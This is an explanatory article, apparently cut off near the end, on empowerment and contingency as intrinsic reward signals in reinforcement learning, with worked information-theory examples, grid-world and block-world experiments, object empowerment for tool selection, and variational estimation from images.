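# Empowerment and contingency as exploration signals in reinforcement learning, and whether they find what an agent can control

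## What empowerment and contingency measure

Empowerment and contingency measure what a learning agent's actions do to its surroundings. Empowerment is the amount of information, in bits, that the agent's actions can carry into its future states. Contingency is the dependence of part of an observation on the action the agent has just chosen. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, have wanted to use these measures to make an agent explore when the task offers no reward and to find the objects it can control, though it isn't obvious that one measure could do both.

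### Reward, and what to do without it

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent is in some state and picks an action by following its policy, a rule (usually with some randomness) that maps states to actions. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. Learning adjusts the policy to increase the total of future rewards. The state is a full description of the world, but the agent often gets only an observation of it, such as the picture on a screen.

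Exploring at random works well when rewards come often, because the agent soon finds one and can build on it. It works badly when rewards are sparse. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the example of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player's character has to cross a series of rooms and pick up keys and torches, and the agent is rewarded only when the character finds an object or reaches the exit. Random actions almost never get that far, so the agent has nothing to learn from. A designer can add smaller rewards along the way, but this usually takes expert knowledge and often produces unexpected errors. In navigation, as Aubret and colleagues point out, rewarding the agent for getting closer to the goal requires computing the shortest path, which is the problem the agent was supposed to solve.

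The alternative is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience instead of receiving it from the task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) requires that this reward depend only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, never on hidden properties of the environment. Aubret and colleagues add that the agent should not know in advance what its observations mean. A bonus for picking up a key fails that test because someone had to tell the agent about keys, but a bonus for having an effect on something, whatever it is, might pass.

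### Counting influence in bits

We can illustrate how to measure "having an effect" with a small screen that shows four things. Four arrow keys move a token one square up, down, left or right on a board. At each step, a lamp goes on or off at random and a clock advances by one tick. A display shows the last key pressed.

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, written H. If a variable takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is minus the sum of p(x) log₂ p(x) over all values. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, two equally likely outcomes have 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. Mutual information, written I, is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an agent in state s that takes action A and lands in the next state S′, the mutual information between action and outcome is

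I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about what comes next before anyone knows the action, and the second is what remains once the action is known. Suppose the agent presses the four keys equally often, with the token in the open, away from the edges of the board. The four items come out like this:

| Item on the screen | Uncertainty before knowing the key | Uncertainty after knowing the key | Information the key carries |
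|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Lamp | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Clock | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Key display | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The lamp varies a great deal, but no key affects it. The clock is perfectly predictable and has no variety. An item scores well only if its first term is large and its second is small, so the measure favours outcomes that are both varied and predictable from the action. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, calls these two requirements variety and controllability.

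Noise in the controls lowers the figure. If the token follows the key with probability 3/4 and otherwise moves in one of the four directions at random, it goes the intended way with probability 13/16 (the random move is sometimes the right one) and each of the other ways with probability 1/16. Knowing the key then leaves about 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the token's position, up from 0, so the key gives about 1.01 bits of information about that position.

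The key display scores the full 2 bits even though it is useless. It also distorts the score of the whole screen. One press of one of four keys can carry at most 2 bits, so the token and the display together score 2 bits, not 4. With the unreliable token, the screen still scores 2 bits, because the display shows which key was pressed even when the token slips.

The condition on the current state, the small s in the formula, is easy to overlook but matters a good deal. An agent might press "up" whenever the clock shows an even number and "down" whenever it shows an odd one. The key then reveals whether the next reading will be odd or even, which is one bit of information about a clock that the keys cannot affect. Conditioning on the current screen removes that bit. Belikov gives a similar warning about an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another, whose actions carry a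 lot of information about where it is and almost none about what they cause.

### From mutual information to empowerment

Mutual information depends on how often the agent happens to press each key. For a measure of what the agent *could* do, that is a defect. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, removed it by borrowing from the theory of communication. They treated the agent's action as a signal sent, its later sensor reading as the signal received, and the environment as a noisy channel between the two. The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input distribution achieves. Empowerment is the capacity of this particular channel, measured from a given starting state:

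E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s).

The environment stays fixed, and only the action probabilities are varied to maximize the information. The original paper summarized the resulting advice to an agent as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

Taking the maximum also gives the measure a causal direction. Mutual information is symmetric between the key and the token, so it doesn't show which affects the other. Klyubin and colleagues note that capacity assumes complete control over the input, so the remaining dependence runs from action to outcome. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in their introductory survey, *Empowerment*, that anyone who estimates empowerment from recorded actions and sensor readings therefore has to rule out a common cause of both.

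When the token is in the open, pressing the four keys equally often achieves the maximum, so its empowerment is 2 bits, or 1.01 bits with the unreliable controls. In a corner, two of the keys push the token against an edge and leave it where it is, so there are three possible outcomes. Equal pressing then gives 1.5 bits, which is below the maximum of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, achieved by pressing each blocked key half as often as each free one.

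The gap between capacity and the mutual information under equal choice can be much larger. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe an agent with a hundred actions, ninety-nine of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent chooses each action with equal probability, the mutual information is less than a tenth of a bit. The capacity is 1 bit, because the agent has two distinct options. They also describe a world of three states, one of which is a trap the agent cannot leave. From a state with two distinct options, the mutual information under equal choice falls to about 0.19 bits over five steps, because most of the 32 possible action sequences end in the trap, while the capacity stays at 1 bit throughout.

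The horizon is the number of steps ahead at which one measures the effect of actions. With two presses instead of one, the reliable token can reach nine squares, so its capacity rises to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The key display shows only the last key, so its capacity remains 2 bits. A longer horizon helps to distinguish something that accumulates the effects of actions from something that shows only the latest one, though it doesn't reduce the display's capacity to zero. In deterministic worlds like this, computing empowerment amounts to counting reachable states, which made it practical for small grid worlds.

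Over several steps, empowerment also depends on whether the agent can react to what happens along the way. The original definition used action sequences fixed in advance (open-loop). A closed-loop version lets later actions depend on what has happened so far, so the agent can respond if the token slips. Salge and colleagues mostly used fixed sequences because they are far easier to compute, and expected the difference to be small in most scenarios. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) compares the two capacities, measuring the closed-loop one over the whole path and not just its endpoint. The closed-loop capacity can never be smaller, because fixed sequences are among the policies it maximises over and the endpoint is part of the path.

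Empowerment counts only effects that the agent can perceive. A companion paper, *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), gives the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, the neuron adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. An effect that the agent can perceive counts whether or not it is useful. An animal in total darkness that can produce a flash visible to its own eyes gains empowerment from the flash, and Klyubin and colleagues say that usefulness "in the common sense of the word" is irrelevant. The key display on the screen counts for the same reason.

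### What an agent could do and what it does

If an agent presses "up" at every step, the token's next square is already certain. Knowing the key therefore removes no uncertainty, and the mutual information between the key and the next square is 0 bits. The agent's empowerment is still 2 bits, because it could press any of the other three keys.

The literature has often used "empowerment" for two quantities. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) separates them and credits the distinction to earlier work by Capdepuy. Potential empowerment is the channel capacity, which is empowerment in the original sense. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular set of behaviours achieves, so it can equal the potential empowerment of the starting state but never exceed it. The paper's example is a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A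 policy that seeks high potential empowerment climbs to the summit, which keeps many routes down available. A set of behaviours with high effective empowerment descends by a different route each time.

The distinction matters in practice because most recent methods work with skills. A skill is a behaviour selected by a code given to the policy. Effective empowerment is then the mutual information between the code and the future state, which is high if an observer could tell from where the agent ends up which code it was following. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe empowerment as a measure of how good a state is, and effective empowerment as a measure of how good a set of policies is from that state. If learning finds a poor set of skills, the result is only a lower bound on the empowerment, and the size of the gap cannot be determined from the bound alone.

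Adding a switch to the screen shows how large that gap can be. The switch is on one square of the board, five squares from the token in a straight line, and the lamp stays off whenever the token stands on it. The token moves reliably again. Over five steps, the agent can now choose between a lamp that is certainly off and a lamp that is on half the time. Choosing between them in the best proportions transmits about 0.32 bits to the lamp. But only one of the 1,024 possible sequences of five keys reaches the switch in time, so an agent that presses keys at random transmits about a thousandth of a bit. In that agent's records, the lamp would look almost as uncontrollable as before, and over a one-step horizon it would look exactly as uncontrollable.

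### Forward and inverse models

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the rules of the screen. If it doesn't, it has to learn them, which it can do in two directions.

A forward model learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. Jung and colleagues trained one on observed triples of state, action and successor state, chained its one-step predictions to look a few steps ahead, and computed empowerment from the result. The formula needs two terms, and the first, the spread of possible futures before the action is known, is hard to learn. For example, Belikov explains that a simple model that predicts a single bell-shaped cloud of outcomes will centre it between the real possibilities. For the token, which always moves, that centre would be the square it has just left.

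An inverse model is a learned predictor of the action from the states before and after it. It relies on the symmetry of mutual information, which allows one to write the same quantity the other way round:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s).

Here the first term is the uncertainty of the agent's choice, which its policy determines. The second is the uncertainty that remains about the action once the outcome is known. Belikov derives from this a reward for each step, which is the logarithm of the probability that the inverse model gives to the action taken, minus the logarithm of the probability with which the policy chose it. On average this reward is at most the effective empowerment, and the two are equal when the inverse model is exactly right.

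We can check this with the unreliable token. When the token goes up, a perfect inverse model assigns "up" a probability of 13/16. If the token followed the key, the step scores log₂((13/16)/(1/4)), or about 1.70 bits. If it slipped, the step scores −2 bits. Weighted by how often each happens, the average is 1.01 bits, the same as before, and calculating it doesn't require predicting where the token will go.

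Guessing which of four keys was pressed is much easier than predicting a screen, which explains a good part of the appeal of inverse models. But an inverse model that sees the whole screen can read the key off the display and get a perfect score while ignoring the token. It is trained only to identify the action, not to account for everything the action changed, so the agent may still control parts of the picture that the model doesn't use.

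### Contingency

In *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012) describe contingency awareness as the recognition that the agent controls some aspects of a future observation while the environment alone determines the others. In a video game, the contingent region is the set of pixels in the next image that would differ under a different action. They turned this idea into a formal definition for Atari games.

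On the example screen, the contingent region includes the squares around the token and the key display, but not the lamp or the clock. This agrees with the table of bits, even for the useless key display. However, contingency in this sense only marks which parts of a picture depend on the action. It doesn't score the situation or distinguish a token with four possible moves from one with two.

Contingency also concerns the next moment. In *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018) used an inverse model to find the parts of the world that depend directly on the agent's immediate action. In many games that is the player's character. The lamp with the distant switch would not show up, since no single key press changes it from five squares away. This is the main criticism *Mega-Reward* (2019) makes of earlier work. It argues that existing methods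 detect only what is under direct control, while the effect of an action may arrive after an unknown number of steps. If a controllable object is one whose future state the agent can change, at once or after some preparation, then a contingent region contains at best the objects the agent can change at once.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Research on both measures tends to mix up three questions: which parts of the world the agent's actions affect, in which states the agent has the most influence, and whether a reward based on either makes the agent explore. A correct answer to one may not help answer the others.

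Contingency measures which parts of the world respond to the agent's actions. Mutual information does too when computed separately for each item, as in the table above, but that table has four rows because someone had already divided the screen into four items. An agent that starts from pixels has no such list. It could label every pixel correctly and still not know whether the token and the key display are one object or two, or whether the token on this screen is the same object as the token on the previous one.

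Empowerment measures how much influence an agent has from each state, as a single number. Jung and colleagues computed it for a standard test problem in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid picks up a passenger and drops them at a destination. With a horizon of three steps, squares in the middle of the grid generally scored higher than corners. The score also rose at and near the square where a passenger was waiting and, once the passenger was in the car, at and near the destination, because the taxi had more ways to affect the world there. This is impressive because empowerment is computed without using the task's reward. But the scores only show which states are good to be in. They don't identify the passenger as the cause of the peaks, so someone who saw only the scores would have to work that out.

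Irrelevant variables can also easily distort a single number per state. On the example screen, the token alone has an empowerment of 2 bits in the open and 1.58 in a corner, so an agent that moves the token has some reason to avoid corners. Empowerment over the whole screen hides this difference. It is 2 bits everywhere, because the key display shows every press wherever the token is. Ji, Lin and colleagues warn that an agent may gain high empowerment by disturbing "controllable but meaningless variables", and in their experiments they restrict in advance the variables over which they define it. That is a sensible fix, but it requires a person to decide part of what is worth controlling.

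Neither definition includes exploration. An agent rewarded for effective empowerment on the example screen can earn the full 2 bits at every step by jiggling the token in the open forever. An agent rewarded for reaching states of high empowerment can go to the middle of the board and stay there. Belikov notes more generally that an agent may settle in a fairly small area that happens to offer many states to switch between. Years earlier, Salge and colleagues wrote that empowerment is "not designed to *explore* the environment" and is meant to pick out preferred states once the agent knows the local dynamics. They saw it as a complement to measures of curiosity, which reward an agent for things such as errors in its predictions.

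Contingency doesn't produce exploration by itself either. When Choi and colleagues used it on hard Atari games, the contingent region gave the character's approximate position on the screen. A separate bonus rewarded the agent for going somewhere new, and it shrank each time the character returned to the same place.

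## Boxes and tools in grid worlds

Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005 because they wanted a single way to rate situations for any body and any task. They drew on the board game Othello, where players should, other things being equal, seek positions that leave them many legal moves. They saw the same pattern in a chimpanzee's status and a person's money. They ran their experiments in grid worlds, where the rules are exact and a program can list every outcome, so faulty learning can't explain an odd empowerment rating there.

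### Counting reachable states

The first grid was infinite and empty. At each step the agent could move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it was, and its sensor measured its position.

In a deterministic world like this one, each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome. Once the actions are known, no uncertainty about the outcome remains, so H(S′ | A, s) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S′ | s), the uncertainty beforehand. As Salge and colleagues point out in their survey, that uncertainty is largest when all reachable states are equally likely. The agent can always arrange this by picking one sequence for each state and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. If N distinct states are within reach, then

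E(s) = log₂ N.

The agent can use up spare steps by staying put, so after n steps it can be in any cell at most n moves away. There are 4 cells one move away, 8 cells two moves away, and 4d cells d moves away. Including the starting cell, the total is 2n² + 2n + 1. Five steps reach 61 cells, so the five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. It is the same everywhere, as expected in an empty world, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another.

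### Adding a box

Klyubin and colleagues then put a box in one cell. In some versions the box was fixed and blocked the agent's way. In others the agent could push it by walking into it. They also varied whether the agent's sensor reported the position of the box along with the agent's own. The five-step empowerment of the cells around the box came out as follows:

| | Fixed box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
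| Sensor omits the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Sensor includes the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

A fixed box slightly lowers empowerment nearby, to a minimum of 5.86 bits, which corresponds to 58 reachable cells instead of 61. An agent beside the box can't enter the box's cell, and it can't reach two cells far behind the box within five steps because it has to go around. Sensing the box makes no difference, since its position never changes.

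With a pushable box, empowerment depends on whether the agent's sensor includes the box. The agent can still reach only 61 cells, but a sensor that includes the box can distinguish two routes to the same cell if they leave the box in different places. The maximum of 7.79 bits corresponds to roughly 220 combinations of agent and box positions. If the sensor omits the box, the empowerment map is flat. The box gives way whenever the agent walks into it, so it never affects the agent's position, and the agent has no other way of detecting it.

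Suppose an agent in a corridor can move left, move right or stay at each of three steps. It starts in cell 0, with a box to its right in cell 1.

If the box is fixed, the agent can end in cells 0, −1, −2 or −3, which gives 4 outcomes, or 2 bits. If the agent can push the box but the state omits the box's position, the agent can end in any cell from −3 to 3, which gives 7 outcomes, or 2.81 bits. If the state includes the box's position, each number of pushes adds its own outcomes. With no pushes, the agent can end in the same 4 cells as with a fixed box. One push moves the box to cell 2 and leaves two steps, so the agent can end in cells 1, 0 or −1. Two pushes leave one step and 2 possible outcomes, and three pushes leave no steps and 1 outcome. The total is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 outcomes, or 3.32 bits.

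The effect on behaviour depends on how these numbers change as the agent approaches:

| Distance to the box | Fixed box | Pushable, left out of the state | Pushable, included in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 4 outcomes (2 bits) | 7 outcomes (2.81 bits) | 10 outcomes (3.32 bits) |
| 2 cells | 5 outcomes (2.32 bits) | 7 outcomes (2.81 bits) | 8 outcomes (3 bits) |
| 3 cells | 6 outcomes (2.58 bits) | 7 outcomes (2.81 bits) | 7 outcomes (2.81 bits) |
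| 4 cells or more | 7 outcomes (2.81 bits) | 7 outcomes (2.81 bits) | 7 outcomes (2.81 bits) |

An agent that seeks empowerment will move away from a fixed box and ignore a pushable box that it can't sense. It will approach a pushable box that it can sense, if it starts close enough to detect the difference in empowerment. Once it is next to the box, pushing doesn't increase its empowerment, because it has the same 10 possible outcomes before and after. An agent that seeks empowerment can therefore approach an object and then do nothing with it.

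Klyubin and colleagues concluded that empowerment "discovers intuitively interesting places in the world." For the pushable box, this was true only in the version where the designer had included the box's coordinates in the sensor reading. Salge and colleagues treat the choice of sensor as a useful way to direct an agent. For example, someone who wants an agent to concentrate on changing its location can compute empowerment from the location sensor alone. I think that is right as engineering advice, but the box experiment can't count as the discovery of an object when the designer supplied the object's coordinates. Later researchers repeated the experiment from images, which don't give the coordinates directly.

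### How far to look ahead

The other 2005 experiment used a 10-by-10 maze with the agent's position as the outcome. Five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to 11 to 46 reachable cells. Cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average walk to the rest of the maze. This is a little surprising, because the average walk depends on the whole maze, while five-step empowerment depends only on where the agent can get in five steps.

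Salge and colleagues warn that the match can't hold in general, since the world may be different just beyond the horizon. They report that Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv found a similar correlation in a grid with a pushable box, but it didn't hold when the box was out of range. The bottom row of the corridor table is an example, since three steps don't reveal the box to an agent four cells away.

Looking further ahead helps only up to a point. In a maze of 100 cells, an agent with a long enough horizon can reach every cell from every other, so every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the map is flat. A sensor that records every action the agent has taken also flattens the map, as the key display did on the example screen. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods who were too powerful to find any structure in the world and had to act through mortals. Someone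 therefore has to choose limits for the agent to make the empowerment map useful.

### Computing empowerment when outcomes are uncertain

Noise breaks the counting argument, because one sequence can then have several outcomes and different sequences can share them. The standard remedy is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto each published in 1972 for communication channels. It searches for the probabilities of the action sequences that carry the most information:

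1. Give every sequence the same probability. (Any starting values will do, as long as none is zero, because the algorithm can never revive a sequence with zero probability.)
2. Work out p(s), the overall probability of each outcome s under the current choice of sequences.
3. For each sequence a, measure how distinctive its outcomes are: d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)], where the sum runs over all outcomes. The average of d(a), weighted by the current probabilities, is the current estimate of empowerment.
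4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimate hardly changes.

In the example of the lamp with the distant switch, the agent can either reach the switch, so that the lamp is certainly off, or stay away, so that the lamp is on half the time. If it chooses each option half the time, the lamp is off with probability 3/4. Reaching the switch then has a d of 0.415 bits and staying away has a d of 0.208 bits, so the estimate is 0.311 bits. The update raises the probability of reaching the switch from 0.5 to about 0.536, and the estimate rises to about 0.317 bits. With further rounds, the probability settles at 0.6 and the estimate at 0.322 bits, because both options then have the same d and the update changes nothing.

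In a deterministic world, one update is enough. If the sequences that lead to an outcome have total probability q, step 4 multiplies each of their probabilities by 1/q, which makes all outcomes equally likely.

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, and every round of the algorithm has to go through all of them. With five actions there are 3,125 sequences of five steps, about 9.8 million of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. In a deterministic world, a program can save work by merging sequences that have reached the same state, but noise generally rules this out. Long horizons therefore require an approximation. Salge and colleagues describe one by Anthony and colleagues, who kept only the few sequences that contributed most to empowerment and built longer ones from where those ended.

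### Letting empowerment choose the sensors

Since empowerment depends so much on an agent's sensors, it might also be a way to choose them. In their companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues put an agent in a grid with a central source whose signal weakened with distance. The agent's sensor had sampling points around its body and reported which one received the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm rearranged the points to increase four-step empowerment.

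In Salge and colleagues' account, the exact arrangement of the sensor's points hardly mattered when the agent started at the centre. When it started seven or more cells to one side, the evolved sensor had a cluster of points roughly where the centre would be, which located the source in two dimensions. Further out still, the cluster became more like a line and gave only a heading. This switch from position to direction was not built into the algorithm. Evolving the actions instead of the sensor gave much less specific results, and many different sets of actions reached the maximum.

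This shows that empowerment can select a good sensor for a given place. But the algorithm only chose where to put sampling points for a signal the designers had already provided, so it could not have created a box detector.

### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

An agent guided by empowerment can change things its sensors leave out, contrary to what the box example suggests. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) built a three-dimensional world of blocks, inspired by the game *Minecraft*, in which the agent could move, pick up one block at a time, and place or destroy it. The agents rearranged the blocks even though the empowerment calculation counted only the agent's final location as an outcome.

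They did so because blocks affect where an agent can go. The unsensed box in the 2005 experiment always gave way, so pushing it never changed the agent's possible positions. A wall of earth or a staircase does change them. An object left out of the outcome can still matter if it affects something the outcome includes.

Each agent had twelve possible actions and looked fifteen steps ahead, so there were about 15 quadrillion possible sequences. To estimate a state's empowerment, Salge and colleagues sampled 1,000 sequences at random and counted the different locations they reached. At each turn the agent simulated every action, estimated the empowerment of each resulting state, and took the action with the highest estimate. Sampling can miss outcomes that few sequences reach. An outcome that one sample finds with probability p is found by m samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. For the switch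 that only one of 1,024 key sequences could reach, 1,000 samples would find it about 62% of the time. The estimates therefore favour places that the agent can reach in many ways. Salge and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because losing one route then matters less.

Three kinds of agent ran for 1,000 turns in a small world with five layers of earth at the bottom. An agent that could climb one block usually dug down and used the blocks to build staircases. A flying agent removed the blocks in the middle, since they were only in its way. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it could not get out of a hole. Its estimate still counted the cells below as reachable, because its sampled action sequences included digging, and not digging kept that option open.

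In another world, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of the land. The agent usually fetched a block from a safe distance, placed it over the lava and crossed. It got no reward for building a bridge and chose each action only for the empowerment of the next state. When the lava spread across the ground instead, agents built islands, dug covered caves or made dams and trenches, and none died in about 50 trials. Dead agents can't move, so their empowerment is zero, which was enough to make the agents avoid lava without any penalty for dying.

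I find this the most convincing of the early demonstrations, because the agents built sensible structures that the designers hadn't specified. But it relies on an exact simulator, so every agent could predict how blocks and lava would behave before trying anything. The structures also all served movement, because location was the only outcome counted. Salge and colleagues suggest that adding nearby blocks to the sensor could produce other kinds of structures.

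### Influence over one object

If a designer is going to choose the outcome anyway, the outcome can be a single object. In 2023, Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi, in *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced object empowerment, which is the channel capacity from the agent's actions to the future state of one object O:

E_O(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; O′ | s),

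where O′ is the state of the object at the end of the horizon. In a deterministic world this is the logarithm of the number of states in which the agent can leave the object. In the corridor, the pushable box can end in cells 1, 2, 3 or 4, so its object empowerment is 2 bits. A fixed box has only one possible state and scores 0 bits from everywhere. Ordinary empowerment mixed the agent's freedom to walk about with its influence on the box, and object empowerment removes the walking.

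Rasheed and colleagues used object empowerment to compare tools. In a 10-by-10 grid, an agent had to move a can to a waste bin. It could push the can with its body, hold it with a picker, or push it with a broom. Averaged over all states, the three-step object empowerment was 0.23 bits for the agent alone, 0.28 with the broom and 0.52 with the picker. They define a tool as useful if it gives the agent more influence over the object than the agent has without it, so the broom meets the definition by only 0.05 bits.

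Ordinary one-step empowerment gave the same map for both tools, because the agent can swing either one into the same positions. One-step object empowerment was 3 bits next to the picker and 1 bit next to the broom when the can was within reach.

They then added empowerment, multiplied by a small weight, to the task's reward. The table shows how many episodes (attempts at the task) the agents needed on average, over ten runs, to learn the best solution:

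| Task | No intrinsic reward | Ordinary empowerment | Object empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the picker, then move the can | 37,438 | 31,003 | 28,841 |
| Move the can, picker already in hand | 15,555 | not tested | 11,672 |
| Move the can, broom already in hand | 52,872 | not tested | 37,658 |

Both kinds of empowerment helped, but the evidence that object empowerment works better than ordinary empowerment is weak, because the difference of about 2,200 episodes is smaller than either method's standard deviation between runs. The horizon also mattered. With a one-step horizon, only the cells beside the can had any object empowerment, which would have drawn the agent past the picker. With a six-step horizon, the cells by the picker had up to 4.3 bits and those by the can up to 3.6, so the agent had a reason to fetch the picker first.

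### Selecting a tool

When there are several tools and objects, the agent also has to choose a tool. In *Object Empowerment-Driven Tool Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Rasheed, Polani and colleagues built a matrix of the object empowerment of every tool over every object, averaged over all states. They selected the tool with the highest value for the task's object and used that pair's object empowerment as an intrinsic reward.

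They tested this in MiniHack, a set of grid worlds based on the dungeon game *NetHack*. The first world contained a tree, a wall, an axe, a pickaxe, a tin opener and a key. The axe scored 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ bits over the tree, and the pickaxe scored the same over the wall. Every other pair scored zero, so the method selected the right tool for each object. The scores are tiny because the tool is out of range in nearly every combination of positions and conditions. The scores can rank the tools, but their size mostly reflects the number of irrelevant states.

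In the second world, the task was to destroy a boulder and a door. A wand could destroy both from a distance, an axe could destroy only the door, and a tin opener and a katana did nothing. For the two objects together, the wand scored 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ bits and the axe 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. With the wand in hand and six steps left, two cells scored 2 bits because the agent had four possible outcomes from there. It could destroy neither object, only the boulder, only the door, or both. The agent learned faster and more reliably with this intrinsic reward. Without it, the agent often learned to destroy only one object.

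In the third world, the task was to push a boulder from behind a locked door to a goal. The axe and the key each had some object empowerment over the boulder at seven or more steps. Neither tool acts on boulders, but each could get the agent through the door. Contingency doesn't capture this kind of delayed influence. However, a tool's score also counts sequences that include the agent's own movements. Once the door is open, the agent can push the boulder with its body, so even a useless tool would score above zero. The 2023 definition avoids this problem by comparing the tool with the agent alone, rather than only checking whether the score is above zero.

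The axe and the key each give 1 bit of influence over a closed door. The key keeps that bit because it can lock and unlock the door again, but the axe's influence drops to zero once it destroys the door. Rasheed (2026), in *Object Empowerment*, measures this difference as persistence. The paper also measures latency, the shortest horizon at which a tool has any influence over an object, and reliability, the influence that remains when the tool works imperfectly. In a test with three pickers, six-step object empowerment reached 4.86 bits beside a perfectly reliable picker and 2.40 beside a very unreliable one. In the unreliable picker's map, the area around the can scored up to 3.81 bits, so an agent following that map would do better to leave the picker alone.

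### What the designer supplies

The results on tool selection depend on a lot of prior knowledge. The program had the exact rules of each world, a list of the objects and their possible states, and a list of the tools and each tool's actions. The task determined which object mattered. Rasheed and colleagues also chose the weight of the intrinsic reward and two horizons for each task, one for before the agent picked up the tool and one for after.

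The results depended heavily on those horizons. In the tree-chopping task, a horizon of eight steps gave 1 bit on the cell where the axe lay and nothing elsewhere. With the axe in hand, a horizon of three steps gave 1 bit next to the tree, because using a tool takes three actions. Rasheed and colleagues explain that they chose five steps for the wand because this put the peak of the map at the wand's location. The resulting reward is close to a hand-made bonus for finding the tool and then going to the object. It is less arbitrary, since the rules of the world determine the values, but the agent doesn't learn from its own experience that axes are for trees.

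It is also unclear how much of the faster learning comes from object empowerment in particular. The 2025 experiments compared it only with a learner that had no intrinsic reward, and Rasheed and colleagues acknowledge that other intrinsic rewards might have helped as much. The thesis includes a preliminary comparison with a bonus for rarely visited states. That bonus also improved on learning without an intrinsic reward, but it didn't direct the agent towards objects.

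Rasheed acknowledges most of these limits. The tool with the most influence over an object may be the wrong one for a given task. If an agent had to learn the rules as it went, its early estimates would be mostly noise, so it might be better to phase in the intrinsic reward later. Rasheed proposes that a program could separate tools from objects by computing the influence of every entity on every other and treating as a tool anything that gives the agent influence over something else. That would remove one of the two lists, but the program would still need a world already divided into entities.

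## Estimating empowerment from images

A program that receives only images has no list of objects to work from and faces far more states than the grid-world programs did. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels can take 2⁴⁰⁰ forms, and exact computation has to enumerate every state and action sequence. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this enumeration with neural networks that learn from the agent's experience. They also argued that working from pixels removes the need to choose a state representation, a choice that had determined the outcome of the original box experiments.

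### Guessing the actions from their result

Their method starts from the form of mutual information that inverse models use, H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s), where A now stands for a whole sequence of actions and S′ for the state at the end of it. The first term is easy, because the agent draws its sequences from a distribution it knows, called the source. The second term depends on p(a | s′, s), the true probability that the agent took sequence a, given that it started in s and ended in s′. The agent doesn't know this probability, so Mohamed and Rezende put a learned guess q(a | s′, s) in its place. They call q the decoder, since it recovers the signal sent (the actions) from the signal received (the end state). The result is a lower bound, which Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, had derived for noisy channels in general:

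I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log q(A | S′, s).

The bound holds because the left side minus the right side can't be negative. For each end state, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and guessed probabilities, which is the sum of p log(p/q) over all sequences, with p the true probability and q the guessed one. Since ln x is never more than x − 1, the sum of p ln(q/p) is at most the sum of p(q/p − 1), or the sum of q minus the sum of p. That is at most zero, because probabilities add up to 1, so the divergence is at least zero and wrong guesses can only lower the figure. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) gives the gap between the two sides as this divergence averaged over the end states. The bound is tight when the decoder is right about every end state that occurs.

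The token with unreliable controls shows how much a poor decoder costs. Its true figure is 1.01 bits. Suppose the decoder gives some probability to the key that matches the token's move and divides the rest equally among the other three keys:

| Probability given to the matching key | Value of the bound |
|---|---|
| 0.25 (pure guessing) | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.70 bits |
| 13/16 (correct) | 1.01 bits |
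| 0.997 | 0.13 bits |

An overconfident decoder does almost as badly as an ignorant one, because each time the token slips it loses nearly 10 bits.

The rules of the environment enter the bound only through the average, which the agent can estimate by trying sequences and recording what happens.

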